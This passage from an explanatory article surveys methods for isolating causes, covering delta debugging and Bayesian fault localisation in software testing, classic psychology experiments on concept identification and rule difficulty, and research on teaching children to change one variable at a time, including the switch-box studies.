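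*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes the method more generally, as a search among the differences between a situation that works and one that doesn't. Besides pass and fail, the method allows a third result, "unresolved", for inconclusive tests. For example, half of a program may not run, which reveals little about why the whole program crashed.

Delta debugging assumes that if a set of pieces causes the malfunction, adding more pieces to that set won't stop it. This holds for a conjunction of parts, but it fails when an extra line of code prevents a crash. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) uses earlier results to estimate how well the assumption holds, and skips tests that are unlikely to reproduce the malfunction.

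Another version, ProbDD, gives each piece a probability of being necessary. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) explains that ProbDD then removes the group with the highest expected reduction, which is the size of the group multiplied by the chance that the malfunction survives without it. If each piece has a 10% chance of being necessary, that group has nine or ten pieces, whereas a group of seven would give the highest expected information gain. ProbDD tries the larger, riskier cut because its purpose is to shrink the file, and a larger cut removes more if it succeeds.

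### Ranking suspects when tests are expensive

If further tests take a lot of time or money, the tester can first try to learn more from the results already available. *BayesFLo* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2026) presents a Bayesian method for this. The number of possible causes is large even for small programs. With ten two-valued settings, each setting can be in the combination with either value or play no part, which gives $3^{10} - 1$, or 59,048, possible causes.

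BayesFLo starts by assigning each single value a probability of being a cause. It multiplies these to get the probability of a combination, so larger combinations start out less probable. A normal run rules out every combination it contains. The method then calculates how probable each remaining combination is, given that each malfunction must have a cause. A tester who knows the program can also give some settings a higher starting probability.

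Ji and colleagues tried this on the aircraft collision system, using a covering array of 19 tests for its 12 settings. A combination of three settings triggered the known fault, but the array was designed to cover only pairs. A random test had a 1 in 18 chance of containing the faulty combination, so 19 random tests would miss it about a third of the time. Two of the array's 19 tests contained it, and the system malfunctioned in both.

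The remaining possible causes were 149 combinations of two or three settings. BayesFLo ranked the true cause first, assigning it a probability of 0.65. Two older methods go through all pairs before any triples, so a tester using them would have had to rule out eight pairs first.

The method is biased towards small combinations, but it ranked a triple highest because that triple, the true cause, is the only combination of up to three settings that occurs in both malfunctioning runs and in none of the normal ones. Pairs could explain the results only if there were two separate faults. With a starting probability of 1/30 for each value, the triple starts with a probability of 1 in 27,000, and any particular two pairs together start with 1 in 810,000. Several two-fault explanations are possible, which is why the triple's final probability isn't closer to 1.

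The figure of 0.65 depends partly on a hint, because Ji and colleagues had doubled the starting suspicion of two settings that were part of the cause. Without the hint, the true cause still ranked first, at 0.55.

Ji and colleagues' second example, on tests of automatic braking for pedestrians, is weaker evidence. They had no documented cause to look for, so they chose a reflective road combined with high speed. They then raised the suspicion of five newly added settings, including speed. BayesFLo ranked the chosen pair first at 0.67, while one of the older methods ranked it fifth. Without the extra suspicion, the pair tied for first at 0.50. Even with it, 39 pairs remained above the 5% level at which they recommend further investigation.

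### When several faults overlap

All these methods become less reliable when a program has more than one fault. Suppose one fault makes the microwave malfunction at "High" for 20 minutes, and another makes it malfunction at "Low" with an old door sensor. The tester starts from a malfunction at "High", 20 minutes and an old sensor. Changing the power to "Low" triggers the second fault, so the malfunction continues and power seems irrelevant. With the power back at "High", replacing the sensor makes no difference, but shortening the time stops the malfunction. The tester wrongly concludes that 20 minutes is enough by itself to cause the malfunction.

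Changing the power to "Medium" would have avoided the mistake. "Medium" is a *safe value*, the term Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2016) use in *Locating Minimal Fault Interaction in Combinatorial Testing* for a value that plays no part in any fault. Testers don't know in advance which values are safe, so Zheng and colleagues prefer values that have appeared least often in malfunctioning runs.

Two complete faults can also be present in the same run, just as one object can satisfy both halves of "(red and square) or (smooth and large)". A tester who keeps each change that doesn't stop the failure will isolate one of the faults, and has to correct or avoid it before looking for the other.

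A fault can also hide another by stopping the program early. *Fault Localization Based on Failure-Inducing Combinations* (Kacker, 2013) defines a failure-inducing combination as one that makes every test containing it fail. In one program that Zheng and colleagues tested, built-in checks sometimes ended the run before it reached the faulty line, so the combination didn't always make the test fail, and their method didn't identify the cause. *Identifying Failure-Causing Schemas in the Presence of Multiple Faults* (2018) found that such masking also makes the standard methods perform worse on open-source software, and developed an approach that reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

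Finding all the faults takes more tests than finding one. Zheng and colleagues' method, comFIL, lists every combination that occurs in a malfunctioning run and in no normal run, then builds extra tests to check these suspects. The extra tests give the other settings values that are probably safe. In a small example with two faults, comFIL found both with 14 extra tests, while an earlier method returned nine suspects. For one version of a real program, it started with 1,663 suspects and needed 149 extra tests. To limit the work, the method in *Efficient and Guaranteed Detection of t-Way Failure-Inducing Combinations* (Arcaini, Gargantini and Radavelli, 2019) looks for every faulty combination up to a maximum size set by the tester.

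## What did the classic experiments on concept identification find?

When psychologists gave people hidden rules to discover, conjunctions were the easiest of all the rules about two features. A conjunction can take a long time to find because most objects don't satisfy it, but in most of these experiments people never had to search for a success. The experimenter either showed them one at the start or chose all the examples and made successes common. The experiments therefore measured how well people isolate the relevant features and how easily they grasp a rule once they have the evidence.

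### A table of 81 cards

The best-known task comes from *A Study of Thinking*, which the psychologists Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin published in 1956. They laid out 81 cards that varied in colour, shape, number of shapes and number of borders, with three possible values for each. The experimenter had a conjunction in mind, meaning a required combination of values, and pointed to one card that fitted it. The participant then picked other cards, one at a time, and learned after each whether it fitted.

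A conjunctive rule can require one of three values for each of the four attributes, or ignore that attribute. That makes $4^4 = 256$ combinations, or 255 if we exclude the one that ignores every attribute. After one success, the rule can only require features that the successful example has, which leaves $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possible rules.

The first card removes about half of the uncertainty about the rule (4.09 of 7.99 bits). A person picking cards unaided would choose one that fits the rule only one time in 17.

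Psychologists call this a selection task, because the person selects the cards. In a reception task, the experimenter decides which cards to show and in what order.

### Four ways to use the same card

Bruner and colleagues described four strategies, which Lyle (1974) explains in detail in *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks*. Suppose the starting card shows three green squares with one border, and the hidden rule is "three green".

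**Conservative focusing** means testing cards that each differ from the starting card in one attribute. Three red squares with one border fail, so colour matters. Three green circles with one border succeed, so shape doesn't. Two green squares with one border fail, so number matters, and adding a second border to the starting card makes no difference. The person finds the rule in four tests and only has to remember whether each attribute matters. Each test provides close to one bit of information. The average over the 15 possible rules is 3.93 tests, the lowest any strategy can achieve if the rules are equally likely.

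**Focus gambling** changes several attributes at once. If the person changes shape and borders together, the card still succeeds, which shows that neither attribute matters, and the problem takes three tests. If the person changes colour and shape together, the card fails without showing which of them mattered, and the problem takes five. Gambling takes fewer tests on average only when most attributes are irrelevant, although Lyle expected gamblers to need fewer. With these 15 rules, changing two attributes first and then one at a time takes 4.27 tests on average.

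**Simultaneous scanning** means keeping all 15 rules in mind and choosing cards that eliminate as many as possible. Changing the starting card's colour separates the eight rules that require green from the seven that don't. A perfect scanner would therefore pick the same cards as a conservative focuser, but would have more to remember because they have to keep revising a list of 15 rules.

**Successive scanning** means guessing one rule and testing it. A person who guesses "green" might pick one green circle with two borders, which shares only its colour with the starting card. This strategy requires little memory, but such a card fits just one of the 15 rules, so its expected gain is 0.353 bits. If the card doesn't fit the hidden rule, the person has eliminated only "green". People who work this way may also forget what earlier cards showed and test for the same information again.

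### What people did with the cards

Bruner and colleagues found that people tended to keep to one approach. Some focused and others scanned successively, but full simultaneous scanning hardly ever appeared. When people had to work without seeing the cards, the scanners needed more tests while the focusers did about as well as before, as the difference in memory load would suggest.

People gambled more, changing more than one attribute at a time, when they could make only a few tests. This makes some sense, because with two tests and then a guess, a person has a 4 in 15 chance of naming the rule whether they first change one attribute or two. The drawback of gambling is that it can take extra tests to find the rule, which matters only if there is time to make them.

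Lyle argued that the list of strategies was incomplete. In a pilot study, 16 of 29 people seemed to use a different one, Mill's method of agreement, in which they collected successful cards and looked for what the cards had in common. Bruner and colleagues would probably have counted these people as scanners, even though they built up the rule one attribute at a time, as focusers do. The method works, but slowly, because two successful cards can share irrelevant features by chance and the person has no systematic way of picking a card that will succeed.

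### Finding the features or learning the rule

A person may fail to solve a concept identification problem because they don't know which features matter, or because they know the features but not how the rule combines them. In 1965, Haygood and Bourne studied these two difficulties separately. They told some people the type of rule and left them to find the features, told others the features and left them to find the rule, and told a third group neither. Learning the rule took less time than finding the features.

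Their experiment was a reception task. Miller (1971), in *Learning set formation and transfer in concept learning*, repeated the comparison with students who chose their own tests. Each student had a sheet of 81 figures and used a penny to scrape off the wax that hid whether a figure fitted the rule. The rule always involved two features. Students had to uncover at least three successes and three failures, counting the starting figure, so the minimum was six figures. The table gives the average number of figures for students on their first problem.

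| What the student had to find | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| The two features, knowing the type of rule | 8.5 | 16.8 |
| The type of rule, knowing the features | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| Both | 8.6 | 25.6 |

Students needed little more than the minimum number of figures to identify AND rules, but two to three times as many for OR rules when they had to find the relevant features. Part of the reason is that the starting figure contained both relevant features, which made it poorly suited to testing an OR rule one feature at a time.

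Miller also counted wasted choices, which logically provided no new information. Students looking for the features of an OR rule without earlier practice wasted 4.9 choices on average. Those who knew the features and were looking for the rule wasted only 1.0. By Miller's count, they could have found the answer in as few as two informative choices, but they uncovered 10.4 figures on average. Students may have made some of the extra choices out of caution, but many seem to have had enough evidence and not yet understood what it meant.

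Practice on one type of rule didn't always help with another. Half of the students solved six AND problems before they met an OR rule. This practice helped those who had to work out the type of rule, but didn't clearly help those who only had to find the features. Their wasted choices rose from 1.3 on the AND problems to 4.6 on the OR problems, which suggests that they kept using a testing method that suits AND rules.

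### Is the evidence scarce, or is the rule hard to grasp?

Neisser and Weene proposed in 1962 that rules come in three levels. A first-level rule requires one feature to be present or absent. A second-level rule joins two features with a single "and" or "or". A third-level rule needs both "and" and "or". The two third-level rules are the *exclusive OR*, which fits objects with exactly one of two features, and the *biconditional*, which fits objects with both or neither. They found that people took longer to learn rules at higher levels, and suggested that people build the complicated rules out of simpler ones.

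Alternatively, people may learn complicated rules slowly because informative tests are harder to find. McGlynn (1967), in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, helps to separate the two explanations. Eighty pairs of students worked with 64 cards, each showing a row of six coloured signs that could be plus or minus. The experimenter told each pair what type of rule to look for and showed them one card that fit the rule. After every card they picked, the pair proposed a rule and heard whether it was right.

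| Rule | Example | Average number of cards |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Black plus and yellow minus | 3.60 |
| Conjunctive absence | Neither black plus nor yellow minus | 3.75 |
| Exclusion | Black plus and not yellow minus | 4.96 |
| Biconditional | Black plus and yellow minus, or neither | 6.06 |
| Exclusive OR | Black plus or yellow minus, but not both | 6.83 |

The third-level rules took significantly more cards than the conjunction or the conjunctive absence. The smaller differences among the top three rows could be due to chance. With only two signs, "not yellow minus" means "yellow plus", so the rules in those rows are all conjunctions in different words.

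For an ideal learner facing the same problems, the two relevant attributes could be any of 15 pairs after the first success, whatever the type of rule. Under an exclusive OR or a biconditional, changing a set of attributes flips the outcome if and only if the set includes exactly one of the relevant attributes. Changing two attributes does this for eight of the 15 pairs, so the expected information gain is 0.997 bits. For a conjunction, the best first test also changes two attributes, and its expected gain is 0.971 bits.

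An ideal learner could therefore identify an exclusive OR from 3.93 cards on average, and no plan for identifying a conjunction can average fewer. The students' average of 3.60 is lower because every rule they proposed was an extra test. There were plenty of informative tests for the hard rules, so the students must have had trouble choosing them or interpreting the results.

McGlynn's measure of strategy suggests that choosing cards was part of the difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs scored about 0.59 for focusing when the rule was a conjunction, but 0.41 for biconditionals and 0.27 for exclusive ORs. McGlynn suggested that the usual strategies break down on the more difficult rules. But the scores aren't fully comparable, because on the difficult rules a pair got no credit for a successful card that changed two attributes at once, even though such a card can be highly informative.

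Giving half of the pairs pencil and paper made no difference. This doesn't show that memory is unimportant in these tasks, because all 64 cards stayed in view, each student had a partner to help them remember, and some of the pairs with paper didn't use it.

### Rules that split the cards in the same way

Supplying all the evidence is a cleaner way to study how people grasp a rule. Salatas and Bourne (1974), in *Learning conceptual rules*, told 96 students which two features mattered, for instance "three" and "yellow", and showed them slides to sort into positive and negative. A quarter of the slides had both features, a quarter had neither, and the rest had only one of them. After each answer, a light showed the correct one. The students therefore only had to learn which of the four kinds of slide were positive under the rule, without searching for the relevant features or choosing tests.

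| Rule | Which slides are positive | Average trials | Predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Three and yellow | 6.92 | 0 |
| Disjunction | Three or yellow, or both | 8.83 | 4 |
| Exclusion | Three but not yellow | 32.50 | 6 |
| Alternative denial | All except three and yellow | 35.00 | 5 |
| Exclusive OR | Three or yellow, but not both | 40.33 | 10 |
| Joint denial | Neither three nor yellow | 49.17 | 9 |
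| Conditional | All except three without yellow | 60.58 | 12 |
| Biconditional | Three and yellow, or neither | 66.42 | 16 |

The eight rules form four pairs. The two rules in each pair divide the slides into the same two groups and differ only in which group is positive. "Three and yellow" and "all except three and yellow" are one pair. Any measure based only on how a rule divides the slides must rate these two as equally difficult, but students took five times as many trials to learn the second.

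Salatas and Bourne tested an explanation that goes back to Bruner and colleagues, who thought that people expect a hidden rule to be a conjunction unless told otherwise. A student with this expectation will classify slides with both features as positive and all others as negative, and will have to unlearn this if the rule is different. Errors on slides with both features were more than five times as common when the rule made those slides negative than when it made them positive.

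The last column of the table gives each rule a score based on this idea. The score is the number of combinations of values that the rule classifies differently from what the student expects, doubled if slides with both features and slides with neither belong on the same side. Salatas and Bourne admit that the weights are arbitrary, but the score correctly predicts the order of the eight averages, apart from two swaps between neighbours.

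The order of difficulty can disappear with practice. Salatas and Bourne cite earlier work by Bourne in which well-practised people learned all the rules equally easily. The preference for conjunctions doesn't appear in every setting either, since adults often have trouble with AND rules when they have to work out what sets off a detector.

The biconditional took slightly fewer cards than the exclusive OR in McGlynn's experiment but many more trials in this one, perhaps because McGlynn's students knew the type of rule from the start. They had no expectation to unlearn, so their difficulty was in using the rule to find the features.

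### Do people learn gradually or all at once?

Many of these experiments were reception tasks, in which the person guesses the category of each card and then hears the right answer. The average score in such a task rises smoothly, which could mean that each person learns gradually, or that each person goes from guessing to full understanding in one step but different people take that step at different times.

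To test whether people learned gradually, psychologists looked only at each person's answers before their last mistake. *Mathematical concept formation in children* explains that if learning is gradual, scores should rise even over these answers. *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem* (Trabasso and Bower, 1964) reports that in problems with one relevant attribute and two categories, scores stayed at 50%, the level expected from guessing.

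This fits a very simple theory, which the psychologist Frank Restle and then Bower and Trabasso developed. A person picks an attribute at random and answers according to it. If the answer is right, they keep their hypothesis, and if it is wrong, they put it back and pick again, possibly choosing the same one. Attributes that are more noticeable have a larger weight $w$, so the chance of picking the relevant attribute after a mistake is

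$$c = \frac{w_{\text{relevant}}}{w_{\text{relevant}} + w_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Every mistake gives the same chance $c$ of solving the problem, however long the person has been trying. The average number of mistakes is therefore $1/c$.

In effect, this person forgets all the evidence after each mistake. If there are five attributes with two values each, someone who remembered every card and always gave the answer that matched most of the remaining possible rules would make at most three mistakes. *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification* (Trabasso and Bower, 1966) reports an experiment of this kind in which people made an average of 5.87 mistakes when shape was relevant and 10.13 when the position of a small dot was.

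### How two attributes can be learned separately

The 1964 experiment applied the theory to problems with two relevant attributes. Orange circles belonged in category 1, orange triangles in 2, blue circles in 3 and blue triangles in 4. One group of 40 students learned the whole scheme. Two other groups of 40 already knew half of it and had to learn either the colour part or the shape part.

If students work on the two parts independently, their chance of getting the whole problem right should equal the product of their chances on each part. In the fourth block of five trials, that product was 0.530, and the observed proportion of right answers was 0.545. Over the full experiment, this calculation predicted an average of 18.37 mistakes per student, and the students averaged 18.65.

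The halves alone took 10.6 mistakes on average, so adding a second relevant attribute less than doubled the total, whereas it can make the search for a conjunction many times longer. The difference comes from the feedback. A student who puts an orange circle in category 2 and hears "category 1" knows that the colour part was right and the shape part was wrong. When a guess at a conjunction fails, the learner finds out only that something was wrong.

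### Testing whether people forget

The 1966 experiment tested the assumption of forgetting more strictly. In one condition, the experimenter switched the rule back and forth between shape and dot position. Whenever a student made a second mistake under the current rule, the experimenter switched to the other attribute so that the student's answer became right, and said "correct."

Someone without memory should find this easy, because the rule will soon match whichever of the two attributes they pick. They should learn as fast as students in another condition, where shape and dot position always gave the same answer and either was enough to solve the problem.

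| Condition | Average mistakes | Chance of solving after each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Shape or dot position, either is enough | 4.14 | 0.239 |
| Shape only | 5.87 | 0.164 |
| Dot position only | 10.13 | 0.095 |
| Rule switches between shape and dot position | 6.75 | 0.135 |

The theory predicted that the learning rates for shape and dot position would add up when either was enough to solve the problem. Their sum was 0.259, close to the observed 0.239. But students learned much more slowly than predicted when the rule kept switching, and Trabasso and Bower concluded that people do remember something. In their revised theory, a person who makes a mistake compares the card with the previous one and rules out any attribute that gives contradictory answers. After a few more mistakes, they forget this and consider the attribute again. Switching the rule slows learning because they may already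 have ruled out the attribute that has just become relevant.

Mendelsohn, in *A Sequential Bayesian Model Evaluation Technique*, tested the earlier version of the theory on individuals instead of on group averages. 74 people each tried 16 problems, and the probability that a person had behaved as the theory describes was at most 0.001 for all of them. A theory can predict group averages well even if it is wrong about every person in the group.

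### Reading hypotheses from unanswered trials

In all this work, researchers inferred people's hypotheses from their mistakes. The psychologist Marvin Levine found a more direct method, the *blank trial*, in which the person answers but isn't told whether the answer was right. With no new information, they have no reason to change their hypothesis, so their answers on a short run of blank trials can reveal it.

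Levine used objects with four attributes of two values each, which allow eight single-feature hypotheses. On each trial, the person chose between two objects that differed in every attribute. Levine arranged four blank trials, which gave no feedback, so that each hypothesis produced its own pattern of choices. Whitebread (1993) reproduces these patterns in *An Investigation of Cognitive Factors involved in the Development of Problem-solving Strategies*. Four choices between two objects can form 16 patterns, so a person who chose at random would match one of the eight hypothesis patterns half the time.

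Adults' choices matched one of the hypotheses more than nine times out of ten. They nearly always kept their hypothesis when next told they were right, and dropped it when told they were wrong. Their new hypotheses also fitted the earlier evidence more often than if they had picked at random. This supports the theory that people test hypotheses, but contradicts the idea that they start afresh after each mistake.

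How much people remember varies with age and from person to person. Whitebread gave a task of this type to 72 children aged 6, 8 and 10 and sorted their behaviour into seven groups of increasing complexity. The groups differed mainly in how well the children combined information from different trials.

### Is a rule hard because it takes many words to state?

None of these learning theories explains why people find some rules harder than others. The standard data come from Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, who in 1961 had people classify eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size, each of which had two values. Every rule made four of the eight objects positive. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but only six types of rule if we ignore which attribute has which role.

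| Type | Example of what is positive | Features in the shortest formula |
|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 |
| III | Large black objects and small triangles | 4 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of black, triangular and large | 5 |
| V | Black objects except the small square, plus the white small square | 6 |
| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of black, triangular and large | 10 |

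People found type I easiest and type II next. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest. Every type had the same objects and the same number of positive examples, so a lack of positive examples can't explain the order. Nosofsky and colleagues found the same order in 1994. But Kurtz and colleagues reported in 2013 that type II lost its advantage when the instructions didn't encourage people to look for rules.

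In 2000, Jacob Feldman proposed that the difficulty of a rule depends on its *Boolean complexity*, the length of the shortest formula that expresses it with "and", "or" and "not". Length is the number of times features appear in the formula. Type II, for example, is "(black and triangle) or (white and square)", which has a length of four. In an experiment with 76 rules, Feldman found that people generally did worse as the formulas got longer.

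Feldman's published formula lengths for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the human order of difficulty perfectly. But Vigo pointed out in 2006 that some of the formulas weren't the shortest possible. Type III, for example, can be written as "(large and black) or (small and triangle)", which needs only four features. With the correct lengths, type III should be as easy as type II, and types III to V should get steadily harder. Shepard and colleagues instead found that type III was harder than type II, and that types III to V were about equally hard.

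Salatas and Bourne's results are a more serious problem. Six of their eight rules have formulas that mention just two features, yet the averages for those six range from 6.92 to 60.58 trials. The conditional took longer to learn than the exclusive OR, although its formula is half as long. This comparison is a little unfair to Feldman, because naming the two features in advance may have encouraged students to treat them as signs of a positive slide. Still, it shows that formula length can't be the only thing that makes a rule hard to grasp.

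### A preference for simple rules

Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman and Griffiths took a different approach in 2008 with a Bayesian model that they called "rational rules". The model has a grammar that builds rules through a series of random choices, such as whether to add another feature and which one. A long rule needs more choices, so it starts with a lower probability. Bayes' rule then combines this starting probability with the evidence:

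$$P(h \mid \text{data}) \propto P(h)\, e^{-b\,m(h)}$$

Here $m(h)$ is the number of examples that rule $h$ gets wrong, and $b$ sets how heavily each error counts against the rule. One contradiction no longer eliminates a rule, so a simple rule with an exception or two can remain more probable than a complicated rule that fits every example. This is one possible explanation for why people are slow to give up simple ideas.

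The model can also explain why type II is easier than type III when their formulas are equally long. Its grammar has no fixed preference among the attributes, but a rule that has already used colour is more likely to use it again. Type II mentions two attributes twice each, while type III mentions one twice and the other two once. If every possible set of preferences among the three attributes is equally likely at first, the sequence of attributes in a type II formula has probability 1/90, compared with 1/180 for type III. Type II therefore has an advantage because it leaves out one attribute, which a person learning it can also ignore.

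"Neither three nor yellow" is harder to explain with the model. It is a conjunction of two absences, so a grammar that treats a feature and its absence alike gives it the same starting probability as "three and yellow", but students took seven times as many trials to learn it. To match this result, the grammar would have to give a higher probability to features that are present. People could have learned such a preference from everyday concepts. The differences disappear with practice, which fits a learned preference better than a fixed penalty for long formulas.

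## Do people change one thing at a time, and does it serve them?

In the card experiments, people had to work out for themselves how to choose their tests. Science teachers, however, teach pupils to change one factor at a time, a method schools call the *control-of-variables strategy* ("variable" here means an attribute). American science standards include it among the skills pupils should learn.

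### What children can do and what teaching adds

The developmental psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget drew attention to the strategy of changing one thing at a time in 1958. They watched children try to isolate the variables in problems about pendulums and ramps, and argued from this that thinking develops from the concrete to the abstract. According to *Teaching the control-of-variables strategy* (Schwichow, Croker and colleagues, 2016), their theory held that children could not use the strategy before adolescence and that teaching could not help them acquire it sooner.

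Both claims were too pessimistic. In *Young Children's Differentiation of Hypothetical Beliefs from Evidence*, Sodian, Zaitchik and Carey (1991) gave first and second graders two conflicting hypotheses and asked them to choose a test that would decide between them. Most of the first graders and almost all of the second graders chose a conclusive test. In *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning*, Moeller, Sodian and Sobel (2022) found that even some children aged 3 to 6 can pick a controlled test when an experimenter offers it. But the children who picked well were no better than the others at recognising when a result left the cause open, so they may not have understood why their choice was good.

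Designing a controlled test is harder than choosing one. Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, studied 87 children aged 7 to 10. In one task, a child set up two ramps, choosing for each a steep or shallow slope, a rough or smooth surface, a long or short run, and a golf ball or a rubber ball. The child then released the balls and saw how far they rolled. To find out whether the surface matters, the child should make one ramp rough and the other smooth and keep everything else the same. If the rough ramp is also steeper, the comparison is *confounded*, because either difference could explain the result.

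Before any teaching, 26% of the second graders' comparisons were controlled, 34% of the third graders' and 48% of the fourth graders'. Chen and Klahr then showed one group good and bad comparisons and explained why each was good or bad. That group's share of controlled comparisons rose from 34% to 65%, and was still 64% a week later on problems with different equipment. Another group only answered questions about why they set up each test as they did, and a third group just kept experimenting. Neither group improved significantly.

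Seven months later, pupils at one of the two schools judged 15 comparisons on paper, about subjects such as baking and plant growth. Among the older pupils, 79% of those who had been trained got at least 13 right, compared with 15% of classmates who had not taken part. The younger pupils showed no reliable benefit by then.

Schwichow and colleagues combined 72 teaching studies with 5,355 students. On average, students who received the teaching scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than those who did not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught student scored higher than about 73% of the others. Studies in which students saw demonstrations of good experiments had larger effects (0.69 against 0.48), but stating the rule explicitly made no clear difference. Chen and Klahr's training combined examples with an explanation, so the examples may account for much of its effect.

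Part of the difficulty may be deciding which question to ask. In *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?*, Kuhn and Dean (2005) merely suggested to low-performing sixth graders that they investigate one factor at a time. The students then became much better at holding the other factors constant, although nobody had told them to.

People who can isolate causes don't always consider all of them when making predictions. In *Reasoning About Multiple Variables* (2007), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn had 30 fourth graders use a computer program in which three of five variables affected an outcome. At the start, none of them made a controlled comparison and drew the right conclusion from it. After several weeks of practice, most could identify the three causes, but they tended to leave some out when predicting the outcome of a new combination.

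Changing one variable at a time works well in problems like these because most of the variables matter. All four mattered in Chen and Klahr's tasks, and three of five did in Kuhn's program. Pupils who learn the strategy from such problems get little practice with ones where few variables matter and it helps to change many at once.

### Vary the suspect or keep it?

Someone who bakes a good cake with honey, wheat flour and butter may think the honey made it good. They could try to test this by replacing only the honey, or by keeping the honey and replacing the other two ingredients. In *Sensible Reasoning*, Tschirgi (1980) offered choices like this to adults and to second, fourth and sixth graders. At every age, people preferred to replace the suspected ingredient when the outcome was bad, and to keep it and change the rest when the outcome was good. According to Tschirgi, only replacing the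 suspected ingredient is a logically sound test.

The preference makes sense for someone who wants the next cake to be good. Suppose that exactly one of the three ingredients made the first cake good, that the substitutes have no effect of their own, and that the baker is 70% sure it was the honey. Replacing only the honey and replacing only the other two both separate "honey" from "flour or butter", so each test has an expected gain of 0.881 bits. But keeping the honey gives a 70% chance of another good cake, while replacing it gives only a 30% chance. If the first cake was bad and the baker is 70% sure that the honey spoiled it, replacing the honey gives the 70% chance and keeping it gives the 30% chance. In both cases, the people in Tschirgi's study preferred the test that was more likely to produce a good cake, and on these assumptions it was as informative as the other test.

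If several ingredients may be necessary, replacing the flour and butter together reveals nothing about whether the honey is necessary. If each ingredient has an even chance of being necessary, this test also provides less information than replacing just one.

In *Clarifying the Causal Logic of a Classic Control of Variables Task*, Lapidow and Walker (2022) make a related objection to Tschirgi's scoring. Participants had heard that the honey mattered and that the flour and butter did not, so keeping the honey and changing the others properly tests the second part of that claim. Lapidow and Walker also point out that the replacements could have effects of their own. If a cake made with sugar is just as good, perhaps the honey never mattered, or perhaps sugar works as well as honey.

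They therefore built a version in which a good outcome and an informative one really did conflict. A toy played music if at least one of the three blocks on it was of a special kind. Participants already knew that certain blocks were special and certain others were ordinary. Three unknown blocks made the toy play, and a character guessed that only the square one was special. Participants could test this guess by swapping in either known special blocks, which guaranteed music whether or not the guess was right, or ordinary blocks, which made the result informative. Each participant faced two such choices, so someone guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Among adults, 44 of 48 chose the informative test both times, as did 24 of 35 fourth graders and 26 of 42 second graders.

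Most people can therefore choose the more informative test when the problem is clear. But missing a tune is a small loss, and someone baking for guests, who has more to lose, might still keep the honey.

### A box of switches

School problems rarely test whether people know when to stop changing one thing at a time. Coenen and colleagues studied this in four experiments with boxes of switches. People began with everything off. The hidden rule was an OR rule, meaning that a light or a wheel came on if at least one working switch was on.

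Their model of an ideal learner calculates the expected information gain of turning on any number of switches, given how many work. With six switches, it is best to turn on three if one works, two if two work, and one if three or more work. With 20 switches, the best number is ten if one works, six if two work, and one if eight or more work. If all but one work, turning on two or more teaches the learner nothing, because the light is certain to come on.

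In the first experiment, 30 adults each had six tokens worth 50 cents apiece and a wooden box with six switches. Every test cost a token, and people who named the right switch could cash in the rest. Half the adults knew that only one switch worked and had to find it, while the other half had to find the only broken one, knowing that the rest worked. Fourteen of the 15 people looking for the broken switch tested one switch at a time, compared with 4 of the 15 looking for the working one. Eight of the people looking for the working switch halved the remaining candidates with every test.

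Coenen and colleagues then ran the task online with 131 people and boxes of 4, 6, 10 or 20 switches. The table shows how many people tested switches one at a time when only one switch worked, the average number of tests each method needs, and what a person could expect to save by halving.

| Switches | People testing singly | Tests needed, singly | Tests needed, halving | Saving from halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
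| 4 | 10 of 16 | 2.25 | 2 | 6 cents |
| 6 | 8 of 16 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 11 cents |
| 10 | 3 of 16 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 20 cents |
| 20 | 4 of 18 | 10.45 | 4.4 | 30 cents |

Most people stopped testing one thing at a time once they had much to gain by switching. On the smallest box, halving saves only a quarter of a test on average, so the ten people who tested one thing at a time there lost almost nothing.

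Across all box sizes, people made an average of 4.17 tests when only one switch worked and 8.91 when only one was broken. Much of this gap arises because a broken switch can be found only by testing switches one at a time. Even an ideal learner would have needed about 3.2 tests to find the working switch and 5.5 to find the broken one. But people fell further short of the ideal in the broken-switch problem, which calls for the one-at-a-time method taught in school. They often repeated tests or turned on several switches at once, and only 43% correctly identified the broken switch, while 76% found the working one.

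In the third experiment, 57 people had to find out which of six switches worked without knowing how many did. On their first test, 58% turned on a single switch and 10% turned on three. Coenen and colleagues suggest that many people test one switch at a time by default. This could also be ideal, because it is the best way to test for a learner who considers every combination of working and broken switches equally likely.

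The fourth experiment gave 37 people five boxes in a row, each with six switches. Before each box, people read a reminder that only one switch worked. Of the 14 who began by turning on a single switch, only one had changed to halving by the fifth box.

People had little reason to drop this habit. Halving saves two-thirds of a test on such a box, but people who tested several switches at once made 2.90 tests on average, compared with 3.06 for those who tested singly. That difference was too small to notice over five boxes. The main advantage of testing several switches together was accuracy. The tests of people who did so identified the right switch 95% of the time, compared with 78% for single testers.

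### Children with the same box

In *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, Bramley, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave 104 children aged 7 to 13 a similar box with six switches. The table shows how many of them turned on more than one switch in their first test.

| Age | One switch works | One switch is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 9 of 24 | 6 of 29 |
| 10 to 13 | 17 of 28 | 9 of 23 |

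Both age groups tested several switches more often when it was useful. The older children also did so more often when it was useless, and only half of them found the broken switch. The statistical support for these differences is modest in the first test, but the children's later tests followed the same pattern.

The younger children tested one switch at a time more often, although teachers find that young children change too many things at once. Bramley and colleagues think that children in school experiments may expect few of the variables to matter, in which case changing several is reasonable. The equipment may also explain part of the difference. The experimenter turned every switch off before each test, so a child who flipped one switch had a controlled test without having to think about the other five. In Chen and Klahr's tasks, children had to match the other variables themselves,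 and no well-matched pair of springs lay side by side on the tray.

### Why do some people stay with single changes?

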